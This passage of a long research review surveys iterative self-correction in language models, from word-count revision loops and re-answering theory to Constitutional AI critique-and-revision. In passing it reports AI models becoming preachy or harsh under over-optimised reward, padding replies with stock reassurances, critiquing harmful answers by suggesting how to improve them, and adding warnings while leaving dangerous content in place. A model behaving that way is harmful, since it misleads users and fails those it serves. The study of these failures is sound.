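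Repetition also strongly predicted failure. The researchers compared exact-length runs that were still unsolved after four revisions. Runs that had only repeated themselves had an estimated 0.047 times the odds of success in the remaining four revisions compared with runs that had no repeats, after adjusting for the current error, missing phrases, the model and other differences. If a run without repeats had a 20% chance of success, a run that had only repeated itself would have about a 1% chance. Repetition may not cause the failure, because a task that is too hard for a model could produce both.

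### Deleting the conversation

A model might repeat a rejected draft because that draft already appears several times in the conversation. To test this, the researchers took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report.

The researchers used 83 such points from Llama 3.1 8B, all with drafts that were too long, and 120 from GLM-4 9B, all with drafts that were too short. After the deletion, the next draft was new 42 percentage points more often for Llama and 49 points more often for GLM. The edits also moved in the right direction more often. But final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. The Llama gain is also statistically uncertain, since one of the two tests gave p = 0.064.

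On the lexical and compositional tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made models repeat themselves more. Across nine combinations of model and task, the change in the share of runs whose next draft was new ranged from −61 to +36 points. Part of this added repetition occurred because, when a model repeats its draft at the first revision, deleting the conversation recreates the prompt that produced the repeat. In 199 of 209 such runs, the model repeated the draft again. Excluding these cases changed the effect for Qwen3 14B on sentence-length tasks from −32 points to +13. Final success barely changed in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

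So the old conversation helps keep some runs stuck, but removing it rarely gets them to the target. The new draft must still satisfy every rule, and the model still tends to add and delete words in the same ways.

More rounds didn't help much. The researchers extended 144 failed runs, 24 from each of six smaller models, to 32 revisions. Twelve succeeded, ten of them from Llama, and 113 were still failing at round 32. The other 19, 18 of them from Gemma, filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before then, so a growing conversation can end a loop before it settles.

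### Reaching a label and losing it again

All of these runs stopped at the first success, so their success rates don't show whether a model would leave a finished draft unchanged. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a loop called iFlip. iFlip tries to change a text just enough for a classifier to give it another label, such as negative instead of positive for a film review. The classifier stays fixed and acts as the critic. A language model rewrites the text up to five times, guided by the classifier's confidence, the words that most affected the classifier's output, or the language model's own written comments.

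iFlip normally stops revising a text as soon as its label changes. When the researchers removed this rule and let the smallest model, OLMo2-7B, keep revising, many texts went back to an earlier label. With the classifier's confidence as feedback, the share of film reviews with a changed label fell from 96.4% to 67.7%. The share fell from 78.4% to 50.7% for news articles and from 66.0% to 34.0% for the premises of logic puzzles. With written comments as feedback, the share for film reviews barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.0%.

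With the stopping rule, a text counts as a success if any version reaches a new label. Without the rule, only the last version counts, so the difference between the two counts roughly measures how often later revisions undid a success. A text with the wanted label was evidently not a fixed point for this reviser, because the loop kept prompting the model for a rewrite and the model kept producing one.

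The stopping rule may have contributed more than the details of the feedback did. On news articles, OLMo2-7B reached 74.2% with no feedback, 79.4% with feedback pointing to randomly chosen words, and 80.2% with feedback pointing to the words that mattered most to the classifier. Much of a fixed critic's benefit can therefore come from repeated attempts and a reliable signal to stop.

The classifier's label is also less reliable than a word count. When Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles using its own comments, 90.0% of the edited articles got a new label from the classifier in the loop, but only 78.2% got a new label from a second classifier. Some edits apparently worked because of quirks in the first classifier and didn't change the topic clearly enough for the second.

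### Correct feedback that doesn't lead to a correct answer

Questions with a single right answer allow a similar test, with a critic that knows the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and the full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and the nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

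Accuracy could only rise, because the loop kept every correct answer and retried only the wrong ones. It typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they stayed 3 to 8% below it.

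The most striking failures were on multiple-choice questions, where the models often stuck to one or two options over many rounds, much as the failed drafts kept recurring. A model that tried each option in turn would find the answer to a four-option question by its fourth attempt, even if told only that its last choice was wrong.

A language model wrote the feedback in this study, so it was not perfect. The researchers had another model classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, still got wrong after ten rounds. Resistance to good feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task and version, and poor feedback for up to 30.8%. The figures of 100% include AIME, where they can cover only a handful of problems. "Resistance" may also be too strong a word, because a model that follows an explanation but can't carry out the next step fails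 in the same way as one that ignores it.

Raising the temperature a little each round hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of what the feedback should have made possible. The researchers found no clear link between this resistance and the model's confidence, how familiar the subject was, or how many steps the problem needed. Different models got stuck on different questions, which makes it less likely that some questions are impossible to correct.

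A more recent comparison, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), suggests that stronger models use feedback better. The paper measured how often a single revision fixed a known problem in an answer. On answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, the larger model succeeded 86.3% of the time without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller model succeeded less often but gained far more from feedback, rising from 42.7% to 77.9%.

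### How close the best models come

The two strongest models tested in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* solved nearly all the exact-rule tasks within eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 3 of its 1,440 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 failed about 15. Both models still needed the revisions to reach these results. The table shows the share of exact-length tasks solved by the first draft and after each number of revisions.

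| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol rarely hit an exact word count on the first attempt, and one round of perfect feedback was usually not enough. But it kept making progress, solving about 29% of the open tasks in the first revision and about 75% of those still open in the fourth, whereas Qwen3 14B had almost stopped improving by then.

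This near-perfect record covers short texts and rules that a program can check. A draft passes an exact-length task if it has the right number of words and keeps the required phrases, even if the writing is poor or its meaning has changed. Some recent models also still revise unreliably. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 17.7% of the lexical tasks, and Qwen3.7 Plus failed 57% of the exact-length tasks, although both received the same complete reports as the top models.

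## Re-answering questions that have a right answer

When a question has a known right answer, researchers can check whether the model is right after every round, even though the model can't. In the simplest version, the model answers a question, receives the question again along with its answer, and answers once more, without being told whether either answer was right. As in repeated polishing, the model is both the reviser and an implicit critic. Much of the change in its accuracy can be described by how often it corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

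### Two rates and where they lead

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, treat each answer as either right or wrong. In each round, a right answer stays right with probability CL (the confidence level), and a wrong answer becomes right with probability CS (the critique score). If Acc(t) is the share of right answers after t rounds, it consists of the right answers that survived and the wrong ones that the model repaired:

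Acc(t) = CL·Acc(t−1) + CS·(1 − Acc(t−1))

Accuracy stops changing at the value L that satisfies L = CL·L + CS·(1 − L), which gives L = CS/(1 − CL + CS). Subtracting this equation from the one above gives

Acc(t) − L = (CL − CS)·(Acc(t−1) − L)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from L by CL − CS, just as each round of the toy word-count loop multiplied the error by 1 − g. After t rounds, accuracy is L + (CL − CS)^t·(Acc(0) − L).

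Suppose CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.2. Accuracy then converges to 0.2/0.3, or 66.7%, and its distance from that limit shrinks by 30% each round. The table shows accuracy from two starting points.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 71.2% | 68.9% | 67.0% |

With the same two rates, the loop raises accuracy if it starts at 50% and lowers it if it starts at 80%, because the final accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

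### A steady average can hide unsettled answers

Average accuracy stays at 66.7%, but individual answers keep changing. At that level, about 667 of 1,000 answers are right. In the next round, a tenth of those (67) turn wrong, and a fifth of the 333 wrong answers (also 67) turn right, so about 13% of the answers switch between right and wrong in every round. A right answer stays right for ten rounds on average, and a wrong one stays wrong for five. Stopping at round 21 instead of round 20 therefore gives the same average score with a different set of mistakes.

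The average also doesn't show which answers are switching. A small group might flip constantly while the rest never change, or every answer might flip now and then.

If CS is larger than CL, CL − CS is negative and accuracy alternates around the limit. This could happen on yes/no questions if a model changed most of its answers when asked to reconsider. With CL = 0.2 and CS = 0.9, accuracy would go from 80% to 34%, 66%, 44% and 59%, approaching 53%. If the model always switched its answer, accuracy would alternate between 80% and 20% indefinitely. Yang and colleagues found CL above CS in their experiments, so they didn't see this pattern in the average.

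### How well the two rates predict accuracy

According to the theory, one round of re-answering is enough to forecast all the later ones. Yang and colleagues measured the starting accuracy, CL and CS from a single round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with real accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on eight sets of questions covering arithmetic, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. The predicted curves followed the real ones closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

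They also gave Llama 3 8B prepared first answers, so that its accuracy started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Accuracy converged to the same level every time. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, accuracy fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point, because the prompt had changed the model's rates and therefore the limit.

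The researchers used eight models and eight datasets but ran only some of the 64 combinations, because running them all was too expensive. Llama 3 8B is the only model for which they showed that CL and CS stay "nearly constant" between rounds. They judged the fit by plotting the curves together. Five rounds is also rather short for checking a limit, since 59% of the original distance from the limit would remain if CL − CS were 0.9.

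The design also helped keep the rates constant, because the model saw only its latest answer. There is less reason to expect constant rates in a loop like Self-Refine, which keeps every earlier draft in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" (correction without outside information). That seems too strong, because the limit is specific to each combination of model, prompt and question set. A low limit for these models doesn't rule out a high one for a better-trained model.

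### Deciding whether to run another round

Another round helps if it repairs more answers than it breaks. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), turn this into a rule using an error correction rate (ECR), which is the same as CS, and an error introduction rate (EIR), which is 1 − CL. The rule is to continue only while

ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc)

In the example above, ECR/EIR is 0.2/0.1 = 2. At 50% accuracy the right-hand side is 1, so another round raises accuracy, but at 80% the right-hand side is 4, so another round lowers accuracy. The two sides are equal at 66.7%, the limit L.

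Liu and Meng call this a stability threshold, but with these rates, accuracy converges on either side of it. The threshold determines only whether accuracy rises or falls on the way.

The rule gets much stricter as models improve. The table shows how many right answers a round can break without lowering overall accuracy if it repairs 20% of the wrong ones.

| Accuracy before the round | Acc/(1 − Acc) | Highest EIR that still breaks even |
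|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 75% | 3 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2% |

At 95% accuracy, a round that breaks more than 1 in 19 right answers loses ground even if it repairs every wrong one.

Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, a harder mathematics set called MATH, and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and OpenAI's o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. An EIR of about 0.5% separated the two groups.

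That 0.5% boundary probably doesn't apply everywhere. By Liu and Meng's own rule, the EIR a loop can tolerate depends on its accuracy and its ECR, so a model that gets half its answers right could tolerate a much higher EIR.

The same study tested a prompt that told the model to verify its answer before changing anything. For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Results hardly changed for models that already had a very low EIR. This is good evidence that the loss came from changing right answers to wrong ones. But with an EIR of zero, a gain of 0.2 points means the model corrected only about one answer in 500, so the new prompt mostly made it leave its answers alone. Liu and Meng suggest that raising the ECR, which real improvement requires, probably takes training.

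### Questions that never recover

The two-rate model can predict accuracy poorly when some questions are harder to repair than others. For example, a model might answer 100 questions wrongly, then have a 50% chance per round of repairing each of 50 of them and no chance of repairing the others. It never breaks a right answer. In the first round it repairs 25 of the 100, so the measured CS is 25%. The two-rate model then predicts 44% accuracy after two rounds, 58% after three and eventually 100%. Actual accuracy is 37.5% after two rounds and 43.75% after three, and it never passes 50%. The measured CS falls from 25% to 16.7% and then 10%, because a growing share of the remaining wrong answers are ones the model cannot repair.

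Yang and colleagues' theory predicts 100% accuracy whenever CL = 1 and CS stays above zero. The *Feedback Friction* loop met the condition on CL, but its accuracy levelled off below the target, as it does in the example. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studied repeated program repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task.

Differences in difficulty between questions can also make a model seem to keep its right answers when it is ignoring them. Suppose it answers every question from scratch each round, with a 90% chance of being right on the easy half and a 10% chance on the hard half. Accuracy stays at 50%, but 82% of right answers are followed by another right answer, because most of them are on easy questions. Only 18% of wrong answers are followed by a right one. The CL of 82% would look like confidence in earlier answers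 that the model never used.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measured how much less accurate a forecast can become when the mix of questions changes. In a single round, a Mistral model re-solved arithmetic problems after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2. The problems came in five levels of complexity. Reitich estimated the two rates on some of the problems and used those rates to predict accuracy on the rest. With the same mix of levels, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When the test problems all came from one level, the error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8 points, which is still large compared with the gains that most correction loops produce.

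The rates also depend on the rest of the model's input. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them stopped passing. When the prompt also included material Mistral had written to help, 100 stopped passing. In another experiment, a Qwen model chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 maths problems. Shuffling the candidates raised the estimated share of wrong answers it corrected from 26% to 35%, and the share of right answers it lost from 1.7% to 8.4%.

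Reitich concludes that these rates describe a particular step, with its prompt, inputs and mix of tasks, and aren't fixed properties of a model. CL and CS can therefore change even when the critic stays the same. For a loop meant to run many times on similar questions, measuring both rates on a sample is still far more useful than measuring only the net change in accuracy, but the rates may not carry over to a new set of questions.

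### Wrong drafts that stay in view

Showing a model its earlier answer to help it find mistakes can also lead it to repeat them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared fresh attempts at a problem with attempts made after the model had seen one or two wrong draft solutions. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, using problems that strong open models solved on some attempts but not others. The prompt told the model to verify each draft before solving the problem. The table shows results for 13 problems from AIME 2025, with 16 attempts per problem.

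| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Scores typically dropped by 10 to 20 points across the study. The strongest models lost less, and sometimes nothing. On one of the competition mathematics sets, two of the smaller models did slightly better with a wrong draft.

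The drafts influenced the models' reasoning as well as their answers. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. After seeing a wrong draft, models produced trees that were more similar to the draft's tree than the trees from fresh attempts were.

Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the models were told that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at attempts in which the model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these cases, Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes beat their fresh attempts, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. The ability to recognise an error seems to be separate from the ability to avoid being influenced by it.

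A wrong draft lowers CS below the success rate of a fresh attempt. If GPT-OSS-20B starts at 51.9% accuracy and repairs 18.8% of its wrong answers, as in the table, it would have to keep about 83% of its right answers to avoid losing accuracy in the first round. This is a rough guide, since the drafts in the experiment mostly came from other models.

As this would suggest, GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly refined its own latest solution. Majority voting, which samples several independent solutions and takes the most common answer, was a better use of extra computation for this model, with accuracy improving steadily as the number of samples grew.

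Fine-tuning could reduce the drag. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. On the 2024 AIME problems, its accuracy after seeing one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. The original model scored 51.9% with no draft. But the trained model made worse use of correct drafts, so CL may fall as CS rises.

### Refining several answers before voting

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, combined the two approaches. Their method samples eight independent solutions and refines each for four rounds. In each round, the same model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and then corrects it. The final answer is chosen by majority vote over the eight refined solutions. The table compares this with a vote over eight unrefined solutions.

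| Model | MATH500, unrefined | MATH500, refined | AMC, unrefined | AMC, refined | AIME 2025, unrefined | AIME 2025, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.4% | 58.0% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 56.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 59.2% | 65.8% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.0% | 81.6% | 60.0% | 67.5% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

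The refined answers scored higher in 11 of these 12 comparisons. The AIME differences are too small to mean much, because one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the gains on MATH500 are harder to dismiss.

Bilal and colleagues found that single corrections were noisy, with some repairing answers and others breaking them. Taking a majority vote over several runs can reduce the effect of this noise. In the example with CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.2, each answer eventually has a two-thirds chance of being right. If nine independent runs each had that chance on every question, the majority would be right about 86% of the time, even though individual answers would keep switching between right and wrong. The benefit disappears if the runs keep failing on the same questions.

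The comparison isn't entirely fair to plain voting. Each refined solution takes 13 calls to the model (one to write it and three in each of four rounds), so the method makes 104 calls per problem where plain voting makes eight. The researchers measured the extra computation but didn't test plain voting with the same amount. They argue that more samples would add little, because solutions to the 2024 AIME problems fell into only about 2.5 groups of similar reasoning on average, even with 32 samples. But more samples could still make the vote more reliable, even if they repeat old lines of reasoning.

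It's also unclear how much of the gain came from criticism. Without the separate critique step, Qwen2.5 1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH500, only 2.4 points less than with it, so most of the improvement there must have come from the extra passes over each solution. Perhaps many of such a small model's first attempts were unfinished or lacked a readable final answer. A second pass would then help even if the model found no flaw in its reasoning.

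More rounds did not always raise the score. With eight solutions per problem, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% on AMC after two, three, four and five rounds. The drop could be noise. The 2.5-point steps suggest the set has 40 problems, in which case the drop amounts to two problems. Still, these results give no reason to run the loop until it settles.

I don't think the two studies contradict each other. GPT-OSS-20B's decline is an average over single sequences of refinement, while Bilal and colleagues tested different models and mainly report votes over several sequences.

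 The two results can both hold, because a vote can improve even when the average single answer gets worse.

### The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. The title became a common summary of the field. Reitich points out that these totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, so it corrected between zero and nine answers and changed between eight and 17 from right to wrong. To keep its score from falling, it would have had to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it made right ones wrong.

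When the experimenters used the known solutions to make GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, the score rose to 195, so the model could fix some mistakes once they had been located for it. Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2024 survey. They found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers succeeded on general tasks, but they found success with reliable outside feedback and with large-scale fine-tuning.

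The main change since then has been in training. *S²R* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to verify and correct their own answers, and tracks how often they turn wrong answers right and right answers wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 open models without reasoning training and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in their own output. Appending the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the ability but rarely used it. The paper suggests that these models had seen few examples of people correcting themselves, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, including when it gets there by fixing a mistake.

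Reasoning models now do much of this checking before they give a first answer. That raises their starting accuracy but may leave fewer easy mistakes for another round to catch. Liu and Meng's results fit this explanation, with a clear gain for o3-mini, almost none for Claude Opus 4.6 and a loss for GPT-5. Some models can now correct their own reasoning, contrary to earlier blanket claims, but asking a strong model to try again can still lower its accuracy.

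Picking out the right answer also remains difficult. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested this on 86 AIME problems, with eight solutions per problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems, but chose a right answer on only 41.9% when relying on its own judgement.

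## Repeated revision under written principles in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI judges replies against a short list of written principles instead of checking them with a program. A program can count words or compare an answer with a known solution, but it can't reliably tell whether a reply to someone planning a theft is harmful. One model uses the principles to critique and revise its own replies.

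Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. They gave it a request designed to draw out a harmful reply, such as asking how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. They then prompted the model to criticise its reply under a principle, and prompted it again to rewrite the reply. They repeated both steps on each rewritten reply, for four rounds in all, drawing a principle at random each time.

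They did this for 182,831 requests, which produced about 731,000 revisions. They then took a separate model that had only learned to predict text and fine-tuned it on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful replies to keep it useful. The loop only rewrote text, and the fine-tuned model's replies never went back into it.

### A fixed list and a changing principle

The model's weights and the list of 16 principles stayed the same in every round, but the principle used from that list changed. Many of the principles were similar instructions to look for anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply. Others were narrower instructions, such as to check whether the reply was suitable for young children, or whether it sounded like a sensitive friend or therapist.

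A reply is a fixed point of this loop only if the model would leave it unchanged under every principle. When principles conflict, there may be no such reply. Suppose one principle sets a target of 60 words and another sets a target of 100. Each round picks one of the two with equal probability, and the model revises the draft to halve its distance from that target. An 80-word draft goes to 70 or 90 words, and the length keeps changing as long as the revisions continue. After many rounds, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 words.

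Bai and colleagues give a real example of a chain that began with a request for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's first reply gave practical tips.

| Round | Critique | Change to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply helps someone commit a crime | Drops the tips, advises against stealing and suggests food banks |
| 2 | The reply is perfect | Rewords it slightly |
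| 3 | The reply should say that theft is illegal and discourage it more strongly | Adds that theft causes harm, and a plea not to commit a crime |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | Drops the legal point and calls stealing wrong |

The model rewrote the reply in round two even though its critique listed nothing to fix. The third critique was mistaken, because the reply already said that theft is illegal. The fourth round then removed the legal point that the third critique had called for, presumably because the principle about children had come up. That principle would come up last in one chain out of 16, so the final wording depends partly on chance. The substance of the advice hardly changed after round one.

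### Scores over four revisions

Bai and colleagues scored each revision using reward models that were trained on human preferences and did not guide the revisions. With each revision, the average harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell, while a score combining both qualities rose. Some loss of helpfulness is intended, because the most helpful reply to someone planning a theft would be harmful.

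When the researchers read the replies themselves, the improvement seemed less steady than the scores suggested. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later ones sometimes helped, but less obviously. The researchers also warned that the scores are less calibrated at higher values. Near the top of the scale, the same gap between two scores may reflect a weaker preference than it does lower down, or no preference at all. Each revision moved the replies further into that range, so the later gains are the least certain.

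Bai and colleagues suspected that the human feedback used to train these reward models was also biased, in favour of evasive replies, because the people who compared replies in their earlier work had often preferred them. But they found that the revised replies were rarely evasive, so this bias is a less likely explanation for the rising scores.

The researchers also tested revision without a written critique. Critiques clearly raised the harmlessness scores of smaller models but made almost no difference for large ones. Many critiques by the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Using more principles didn't noticeably change the harmlessness score, but it made the revisions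 more varied.

### Reinforcement learning that ran too long

In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful request, and a language model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it as the fixed critic in reinforcement learning.

Too much of this training led to over-optimisation, in which the model became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. One over-trained model correctly rejected the idea that white people are superior, then assured the questioner that they were "valued and worthy".

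Bai and colleagues responded by changing what the critic rewarded. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, and they spread the comparisons over 16 principles instead of relying on one. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its preference labels were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers also limited them to between 40% and 60%. A 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6 and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4, so the limit greatly reduced the extra reward for extreme replies.

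The researchers judged most of these remedies by reading replies, so it's hard to say how much each one helped. Some formulaic language survived. In the paper's sample replies, a model trained with the step-by-step labels wrote "I'm here to support you" both to someone with a violent husband and to someone who had asked whether Asians can be trusted. The researchers suggested updating the reward model with fresh AI judgements during training, in which case the critic would no longer be fixed.

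### Moral self-correction over ten rounds

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) also studied whether an instruction alone can make a model avoid harmful replies. They found that this ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and generally grew with model size.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of repeating the instruction every round. They used the much smaller Zephyr 7B for four text tasks: avoiding social stereotypes, recognising harmful replies, completing sentences without toxic language, and writing sentences from lists of concepts. They used GPT-4 for two tasks with images. The sentence tasks ran for ten rounds and the others for five, with the whole conversation kept in the prompt.

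Performance improved and then levelled off on all six tasks. Multiple-choice tasks typically settled after the first round, while toxicity took about six rounds on average. The stereotype prompt included an instruction to keep the answer if the model was very confident it was unbiased, which probably helped the answers settle quickly. The toxicity prompt had no such instruction and requested a less toxic sentence every time. But a toxicity score can't fall below zero, so it has to level off eventually even if the sentences keep changing.

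Liu and colleagues propose that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which makes the model less uncertain about what to write, so its replies vary less. They measured the concept by training a simple classifier on toxic comments and comparing its direction for non-toxic text with Zephyr's internal activations. They measured uncertainty in the sentence task by how much the meaning varied between possible replies. The concept measure settled over the rounds, and uncertainty fell.

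They also used the change in the concept measure between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen, and were right 83% of the time. This supports a link between the two, but it doesn't show that the concept causes the fall in uncertainty. Both could be responding separately to a prompt that accumulates copies of the same instruction.

When the researchers asked for a more toxic sentence in every round, the concept measure also settled, but at a more toxic level than with no correction. A single immoral instruction midway through a moral sequence immediately made the measure much more toxic. Convergence is therefore little evidence that a model has good values, because the same model settles on whatever the instruction asks for.

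### Constitutional AI in small models

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the whole procedure with Llama 3 8B. The model criticised and revised its replies to harmful questions, then trained on about 10,000 of the revisions. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose between pairs of the model's replies, and Zhang trained the model on those choices with DPO.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. The score dropped by one point in the second turn, compared with 0.2 in the first. Some replies ended with the model repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day.

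Zhang traced the repeated sentences to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to repeat emojis and extended this to whole sentences. A stylistic quirk in repeated revisions can therefore get worse when a model is trained on them. Zhang argues that larger models are robust to this, but the comparison is with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which also differed in data and training method, so size may not be the reason.

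In a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang had GPT-4o-mini remove emojis and repeated endings before each stage of training. The training curves were smooth, but they can't show on their own that the model has stopped repeating itself, and Zhang had not yet tested the final model for helpfulness, safety or repetition.

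Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the critique and revision steps. They removed the tendency to refuse from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then ran one round on 90 harmful requests without any retraining. The two Llama-based models improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques included ways to improve a harmful answer. More rounds with such a critic could make the replies more dangerous.

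A lack of knowledge does not fully explain the critics' failures. After losing its refusals, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, but it could still identify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test.

### Better conduct or a stable manner of speaking

A moral score that levels off could mean that the model now behaves better, or that it has settled into phrasing that scores well. The first revision in the grocery example clearly improved the model's conduct, because it removed the tips for stealing. There is also evidence from outside the loop, since people in new conversations found the model that Bai and colleagues had fine-tuned on revisions less harmful than the helpful model that had written them. The drop in successful attacks on Zhang's model also suggests that behavior improved.

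The results on stereotypes are harder to interpret. Every question in that test left out the information needed to answer it, so "unknown" was always correct. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would get a perfect, stable score without recognising any stereotypes.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, checked whether small models recognised the stereotypes they avoided. When a model had given the unbiased answer, it correctly identified the stereotype 63% to 67% of the time, depending on the category, on a yes/no question where guessing would score about 50%. They also fine-tuned models on short texts about such situations. Removing the sentence that pointed out the stereotype improved the models' answers in nearly every case, while removing the sentence that described the right action made them worse. The models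 seem to have learned which answer to give without learning why. An earlier paper, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), similarly concluded that models are not morally sensitive and don't use outside feedback effectively.

A model can avoid a stereotype without explaining it, and the reader may care only that it was avoided. Being able to explain the problem matters more in unfamiliar situations, where a learned phrase may no longer fit, and also when polite wording hides a harmful answer. In Chacón Menke and Tan's tests, Llama 3.1 often identified the harm in its reply but added warnings instead of removing the dangerous content.

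On this evidence, the first round of revision often improves the model's behavior, while later rounds mostly change the wording. A better test would be to remove the warnings and apologies from the replies after each round, then ask experts whether the remaining text would still help someone cause harm.

### Use of the method since 2022

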